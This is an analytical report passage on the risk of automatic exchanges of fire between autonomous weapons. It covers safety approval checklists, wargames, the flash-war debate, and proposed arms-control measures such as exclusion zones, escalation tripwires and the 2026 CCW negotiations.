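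Hegseth's Project Agincourt, announced on 30 September 2026, is to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects a joint task force to handle operational testing, and describes a Senate bill that would give a new robotics command its own authority to test. Support in Congress for the new command looked uncertain in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. A single command could test its own systems together, which separate services find hard, but the organisation that wants the weapons would also judge them.

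The project's leaders wrote in October that the military would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that they also want each regional commander to choose a different mix. Combat performance is good evidence that a weapon hits its targets but poor evidence about rare interactions, for the reasons behind the 3/n rule. Each regional mix would also have its own matrix.

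### British rules

Britain relies more on a written argument for safety. Under Defence Standard 00-56, which covers safety management for military equipment, the supplier produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For fire loops, this has an advantage over a list of tests because the argument has to cover the environment where the system will operate, and it no longer applies if a neighbouring battery changes that environment.

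Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires it to review the legality of new weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. The British government's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase about human judgment, this wording leaves room for supervised autonomy.

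The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the document was full of errors and had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people who wrote it had largely assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. People who assess air defences could easily make the same assumption about batteries that have stood side by side for years without incident.

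### Deciding whether to approve a set of systems

An approval should list the exact systems, software versions, positions and alert states it covers, and its expiry date. Refusing to approve the full set doesn't have to leave a base undefended. In the example, A and B could run without C, or all three could run with a cap of two engagements each until testing is finished. A commander who faces an attack tomorrow may reasonably accept more risk than one in peacetime, but should record that choice in writing and set an early date to review it.

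The full set should be approved only if every row in this checklist falls in the "Approve" column. A single entry under "Refuse" is enough to stop the set from running together.

| Question | Approve | Restrict | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link diagram cover every system in range? | Yes, and a second analyst has checked the omitted links | One system's details are missing: keep it out of range | An owner withholds details and the systems cannot be separated |
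| Can effects return to a system that has fired? | No, or every such path has been tested | Some paths are untested: block them with separate sectors or firing limits | Untested paths remain open |
| What is the upper bound on R in the worst alert state? | Clearly below 1 | Below 1 only for some systems or alert states: allow only those | 1 or above for every useful combination |
| How many engagements would one first error cause? | A number the commander has accepted in advance | Too many: cap engagements or require approval for each shot | Too many even with a cap |
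| How many first errors are likely before the approval expires? | Well below one | About one: shorten the hours or clear friendly flights from the area | Several |
| How long do the slowest stops take? | Within the limit, with links cut and the network overloaded | Within the limit only with a person at each weapon: post one there | Over the limit, or not measured |
| Do surprised crews stop a false engagement in time? | Nearly always | Sometimes: add an automatic cut-off or require approval for each shot | Rarely, and nothing else limits the firing |
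| Does the defence still stop a realistic raid with all safeguards on? | Yes | Only against some threats: tell the base which ones | No, and crews would switch the safeguards off |
| Are the installed versions the ones that were tested? | Yes, on every system | One differs: switch it off until it has been retested with the others | Nobody knows |
| Can a named person withdraw the approval at once? | Yes, for all systems | Only for some: run only those | No |

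## Loops between opposing forces, and agreements to prevent them

A commander who lacks details about one system on a base can keep the whole set of systems switched off, but can't do the same with an opponent's weapons that are already within range. The opponent keeps its classifiers, firing rules and alert states secret, and it won't join a test or share launch data. No headquarters can stop both sides. One side may also intend to return fire, so an exchange that an engineer would call a fault may be that side's policy.

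### What one side can calculate alone

Suppose two forces, X and Y, face each other. An attack here means engaging the other side's forces, not shooting down an incoming missile. On average, each attack by Y provokes *a* automatic attacks by X, and each attack by X provokes *b* by Y. As for any two systems, R is the square root of *ab*, but here it counts correct return fire as well as mistakes. X can measure *a* by feeding its own systems simulated attacks. It has to guess *b* from intelligence, and Y can change *b* with a software update.

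In a hypothetical case, two sides, X and Y, each have ammunition for 12 attacks and answer every attack with two of their own ten seconds later. X attacks once by mistake. Y answers with two attacks, X with four and Y with eight. X then launches its last seven and Y its last two. Both sides run out of ammunition within 50 seconds, and only the first of the 24 attacks was a mistake.

X can shorten this exchange without Y's cooperation by letting its systems shoot down incoming missiles automatically but requiring a person's approval to fire at whatever launched them. Both *a* and R then fall to zero, however aggressive Y's rules are, and the exchange stops after three attacks unless someone on X's side decides to reply. This slows X's counter-attack, which could matter a great deal if Y's first missiles disable X's launchers. A loop is also still possible, because Y's sensors might mistake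 X's interceptors for attacking missiles.

The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that nobody could train for, test or fully foresee what happens when two adversaries' autonomous systems interact at high speed. That is true of the whole exchange, but X can still test its own side. If X's systems never return fire automatically, X needs to know much less about Y's.

### Altmann and Sauer's crisis scenario

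In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer describe how a loop between opponents could begin. In their scenario, two states in a severe political crisis believe that war could break out, and each has deployed swarms (large groups of cooperating drones) close to the other's. The software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire.

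Then one swarm's software detects what looks like an attack. The cause could be sunlight that a sensor registers as a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre by the other side, or a malfunction. The software either evades or counter-attacks. If it counter-attacks, the other swarm is under real attack, and its software must also either evade or counter-attack. The crisis could become a war, or a war already under way could become more violent, before anyone has checked the first signal.

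Altmann and Sauer contrast this with the false alarms of nuclear attack during and after the Cold War, one of which began when somebody accidentally fed a training tape into a warning system. People had 10 to 30 minutes to check an alarm about ballistic missiles and several hours to check one about bombers, and each time they held back. Two swarms a short distance apart would leave no time for such checks, and nobody could halt both.

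Each step is plausible, but the scenario needs several conditions at once. Both sides must have allowed their software to counter-attack without approval. If either swarm only evades, the exchange stops. The forces must also be close together or have very fast weapons. A missile at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, but a small drone at 30 metres per second needs 100 seconds, long enough for a prepared crew to approve or refuse a counter-attack. Altmann and Sauer limit the argument to opponents who both have autonomous weapons. Their evidence that the exchange could escalate out of control is the textbook prices and the flash crash, which give no estimate of *a* or *b* for any weapon.

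They also explain why such an exchange might not stay local. Autonomous swarms could threaten the missile submarines, antennas and command systems that nuclear forces depend on. A government that saw swarms fighting near these systems might fear losing its ability to retaliate, even if the attacker did not plan to take it away. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), a commentary on confrontations between the United States and Russia, also predicts that these weapons will make crises less stable.

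Altmann and Sauer think that swarms would also make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting, because swarms are cheap and hard to defend against, and using them puts none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. Although such an attack is not itself a fire loop, fear of being attacked would give both sides a reason to keep their systems on automatic, which a fire loop requires.

### RAND's wargame of 2020

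The American research institute RAND tested a crisis of this kind in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies such as Japan and South Korea had all deployed large numbers of AI-equipped weapons. According to the report's summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

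The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy foundation, published an account of the moves in December 2020. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system advising Chinese commanders. The attack had little effect because China's carriers were not very modern. American and Japanese warships then exercised around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully autonomous, and the Chinese only watched.

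China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When the United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a large missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

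None of these moves involves one automated weapon firing in reply to another. In the foundation's account, the allies made the decision to sink the submarine over the course of a campaign, and that decision turned a contest between machines into one with human deaths. The moves illustrate misunderstanding better than speed. The Americans could not tell what an AI's blockade of one port was meant to achieve, and attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft may have seemed less risky than they were.

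RAND also concluded that escalation is least likely if people make the decisions and most of the equipment within reach of the enemy is uncrewed, and most likely if machines decide and people are within reach. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, and China to the more dangerous one. However, the safer arrangement also left the allies reacting to China's moves, which would discourage a military from choosing it.

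Players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, which may be the most useful observation for understanding fire loops. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, had explored similar reasoning in a 2019 paper. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an unsigned magazine-style article from 2026, describes how Horowitz imagined President Kennedy in 1962 programming weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that ran the blockade of Cuba. The threat would be credible because nobody could withdraw it at the last moment. If governments think this way, they are most likely to switch to automatic fire when opposing forces are close together and tensions are high.

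One game can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but it gives little evidence of how likely it is. A game that escalates in only one play in twenty could still escalate the one time it is played. The result also depends on who plays. RAND calls the study exploratory, and Wong, in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), describes a good game as one that raises questions and leads players to new insights. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) calls for wargames designed like experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis, so that the field can "move beyond anecdote". Testing RAND's claim about speed would require many plays that differed only in how fast the systems reacted.

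### Later games with automatic fire

In autumn 2025, the Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a game in which an automated weapon fired by mistake. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, whose writer took part, American congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese officers during a crisis over Taiwan. They had the option of using an AI system that coordinated the defences of all Chinese ships in the region and had been 95% accurate in tests. They switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the story, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship anyway and killed several people. The crisis then grew through patrols and alliance plans, not automatic return fire.

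The malfunction was scripted, so the game provides no evidence about how often such systems misfire. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional US–China crisis, also used a scripted misfire. Scripting makes sense for studying how people respond to an accident, because researchers can't wait for one to happen by chance. But it means these games shouldn't be counted as cases in which automation caused a crisis.

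The players' choices are more informative. Every group in the 2025 game kept the requirement for human approval, however dangerous the crisis became and despite assurances that the system was reliable. This is weak evidence that officials would be reluctant to allow automatic fire, because the players were in a Washington conference room and faced no real attack. In RAND's game, by contrast, the American and Japanese side had put its ships' missile defences on full autonomy before anyone had fired.

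### The dispute over flash war

Some scholars doubt that armed forces will ever hand machines enough decisions for a flash war to happen. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that present-day AI is automated prediction, which is useful only with good data and human judgement about what to do. Companies have both because they work under stable laws and standards. Both are scarce in war. Wars are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and the enemy tries to make the next case different from the last.

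Lindsay reviews eight conditions under which machine learning works well, drawn from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include clearly defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback and a task that changes slowly. Combat usually fails to meet them. He points out that if AI made war faster, it would undermine the condition that the task change slowly. He expects armed forces that adopt AI to add more procedures around it and to use it mostly in settings that are already well ordered.

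His main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American programme to build an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from one of its advisory panels, argued that fire-control software must make assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically before its first use. Programmers had often made military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a nuclear missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

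Parnas's argument also supports the worry about fire loops. Being unable to test software against the real opponent is a good reason not to build such a system, but if an army builds it anyway, a first mistake becomes more likely. Lindsay accepts that automation works when an organisation has a stable, well-defined problem. Air and missile defence is closer to this than almost any other military task, because it mostly involves sorting tracks into a few classes. His argument is therefore convincing against the idea of machines running a campaign, but much less convincing against the idea of two ships' automatic defences firing at each other.

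Other sceptics accept that machines may exchange fire but expect leaders to decide what happens next. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that human decisions remain central to managing a crisis, and that not knowing an enemy's algorithms raises the risk of escalation only once fighting has begun. This argument is more reassuring about the days before a clash than about a fire loop, which starts with a shot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article, lists accidents and machine speed among the risks but describes the overall effect as uncertain. It predicts that stability between nuclear powers will depend mainly on whether each could still retaliate after a first strike.

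AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will not let machines decide to use nuclear weapons, because an enemy could manipulate the data such a system received, there are no examples of nuclear war to train it on, and American law and international agreements stand in the way. These are good reasons to think that people would have to order any nuclear launch, but two conventional systems could still start a clash that leads a government to consider one.

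Past incidents offer some evidence that leaders can contain a clash. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and the American crew had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held them. In 2023 a Russian fighter harassed an American MQ-9 drone, forcing it to crash into the Black Sea. Neither incident led to war, but neither involved a weapon that would automatically shoot back, and the Chinese pilot was the only person killed. Leaders might find it harder to hold back after two warships had fired all their ammunition at each other within a minute.

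"Flash war" can mean a local exchange of fire between automated systems, or a war that grows out of such an exchange before leaders can prevent it. The evidence is not conclusive for either danger, but it is stronger for a local exchange. In 1991 one ship's decoys triggered another ship's automatic gun, and in 2003 a pilot fired on a radar because it had mistakenly tracked the aircraft. Automatic return fire would turn either sort of event into an exchange, although nobody has documented an exchange between two automated systems.

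There is no comparable evidence that a war could start without any leader choosing it. A local exchange ends when the systems within range have run out of ammunition or been destroyed. It would spread further only if someone ordered other forces to join or had already decided to let distant systems react automatically. It is more plausible that leaders would choose war in the next few hours, after heavy losses and with poor information about who fired first. RAND's game shows how people can escalate after misreading a machine's actions, but not how often they would.

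### Distance and limits on return fire

An agreement between opponents must either act within the reaction interval or lengthen it, and each side must be able to check that the other is complying. Measures within one force can often avoid these requirements. Autonomy makes compliance hard to check. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomy is largely a matter of software, which is easy to copy. Inspectors could count drones or launchers, but they could not tell from the outside whether a person must approve each shot.

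| Remedy | Does it act within the reaction interval? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or an exclusion zone | It lengthens the interval | Yes, with radar and satellites, but poorly under water |
| Human approval for return fire | Yes, by preventing an automatic reply | Only when somebody has already fired |
| Rules for encounters | Yes, if the software applies them | Movements can be checked, firing rules cannot |
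| Automated escalation tripwires | Yes | Hardly |
| An incident channel | No | Each side knows whether the other answers, but not whether its explanation is true |

Distance is the easiest remedy to check. A missile that crosses three kilometres in ten seconds needs 200 seconds to cross 60. In the invented exchange between X and Y, intervals of 200 seconds instead of ten would stretch 50 seconds of fighting to more than 16 minutes, long enough to give several chances to stop it. A missile flying three times as fast would cut the 200 seconds to about 67, so the size of a zone would have to be based on the fastest weapon on either side.

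Keeping away is politically difficult because, in a dispute over islands or a strait, it may look like giving up the claim. When the allied fleets in RAND's game withdrew out of missile range, China declared victory. Two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing to keep only their uncrewed or automatic weapons apart, while crewed ships continued to patrol. But each side would have to trust that the other's crewed ships had not set their defences to return fire automatically.

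### Rules for encounters

The usual model for encounter rules is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It set rules for how warships and aircraft behave near each other, including a ban on ships simulating attacks by aiming their weapons at passing ships. It did not limit how many weapons either navy had. A simulated attack could trigger an automated system, so rules of this type could prevent some first errors.

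Existing rules fit uncrewed systems badly. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes how a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone. Those actions would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Other rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting a human lookout at all hours.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart, proposes new rules for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. Shugart notes that adversaries have agreed on rules for military encounters before, even in tense periods. He developed several options, from an American statement of norms to extensive negotiations with China, and tried them in a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution. In the game, set in about 2030, an American carrier group supported the Philippines in the South China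 Sea, and the United States and China each deployed many uncrewed craft.

According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), the experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China rejected or violated them. Shugart's reasons are that the United States would probably program its craft this way anyway, that a public statement puts pressure on China, and that predictable behaviour by even one side reduces the risk of an accident. The last reason also applies to loops, because in the case of X and Y, X could bring R to zero without Y's agreement. But the conclusion is the judgement of a group of experts in one game, and nobody measured accidents with and without the rules.

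Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021, modelled on the 1972 agreement, to set expectations for how autonomous systems behave near another country's forces. Such an agreement has an advantage over most diplomacy because its rules can be built into the software. A drone programmed to keep two kilometres from foreign warships, or to turn away after a warning, can comply without anyone making a phone call. In ordinary encounters, the other side can observe whether the drone follows these rules and record violations.

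It is much harder to check whether a drone follows a rule about shooting. A drone could keep its distance for years and still carry software that returns fire at once. An opponent might also learn the rules and exploit them, for example by driving drones out of an area with repeated warnings. These are reasons to write clear rules about movement and signals, where each side can check the other, and to avoid treating compliance with them as proof of how a system would react to an attack.

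### Automated tripwires and the US–China channel

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, reported the concern that autonomous weapons could lead to uncontrollable escalation. It suggested that countries discuss building "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems. These are cut-offs that opponents agree to adopt to prevent a conflict from escalating automatically.

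The tripwire could work within the reaction interval because no person has to act. Suppose X and Y both program their systems to stop after two attacks and wait for a person. X fires once by mistake, Y replies twice and reaches its limit, and X replies once and reaches its own. The exchange ends after four attacks instead of 24. If only X has the tripwire, Y replies twice more to X's second attack, and the exchange ends after six.

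Neither side could easily confirm that the other had installed a tripwire. Inspecting the software would reveal weaknesses in the weapon, and the owner could replace the software as soon as the inspectors left. Observing an exercise would show that the system can stop, but not that it would stop in a crisis. As with any cut-off, an enemy could trigger the pause on purpose, so a tripwire is safer if it stops only return fire and leaves each side free to shoot down incoming missiles. A tripwire is useful even if only one side has it, so a country can adopt one without first solving the verification problem.

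On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a broader dialogue on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). A channel between officials would be too slow to interrupt a fast loop. If officials took five minutes to reach the right people and explain what had happened, X and Y would have run out of ammunition long before then.

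A direct line between governments could still help keep a local exchange from becoming a war. One government could tell the other that its system had misfired, that it had ordered its forces to stop and that no further attack was coming. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow served a similar purpose. But an attacker would say the same thing. The explanation would be more believable if the caller had already stopped firing, which the other side can observe, and offered to share the logs of the first shots. Both sides would have to agree before an incident on what such logs contain.

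### The expert group's text of September 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts worked for three years on elements for a possible instrument and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. An automatic transcript of the meeting is on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* page.

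By his account, the elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, confirm that the laws of war apply, and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with those laws. They also cover accountability and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Read strictly, this requirement would cover how the weapon reacts to an opponent's automatic fire, which its owner cannot fully know.

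In den Bosch's summary doesn't mention interactions between autonomous weapons, a person's ability to intervene or the deactivation of a weapon that goes wrong, so the text itself may or may not cover them. France said that the experts still needed to work on technical standards for tests, legal reviews of modified systems and limits to a system's ability to change its own mission settings. Those limits matter for fire loops because a system might relax its own firing threshold during a chain of engagements. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought about major changes in the last week and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

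### The review conference and the positions of the main states

In September the delegations agreed that the work should continue under the convention, but they disagreed about its aim. Austria, South Africa, Panama and Switzerland wanted a mandate to start negotiations. Switzerland sought a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. France was willing to negotiate an instrument but would accept a weaker mandate if others did.

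Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. India asked for enough time to deliberate further and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. Britain, Japan and South Korea also stressed consensus or the participation of the major military powers.

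The United States proposed a mandate of several years, with more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to these weapons, to build confidence. States could share their procedures for stopping a weapon or approving return fire without revealing the exact conditions that trigger it. But a state could describe good procedures that its forces don't follow.

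The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate. Anews reports that the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

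The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It also noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier, in a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee.

A prohibition on unpredictable weapons would not cover fire loops if it judged each weapon alone, as the policy section of the American directive does. The experts would have to address interactions between opponents' systems explicitly, for example by requiring a person's approval before an autonomous weapon fires back at another country's forces. Even if the group finishes on time, it will not deliver its recommendations until late 2028, and a binding protocol would then apply only to states that accepted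 it.
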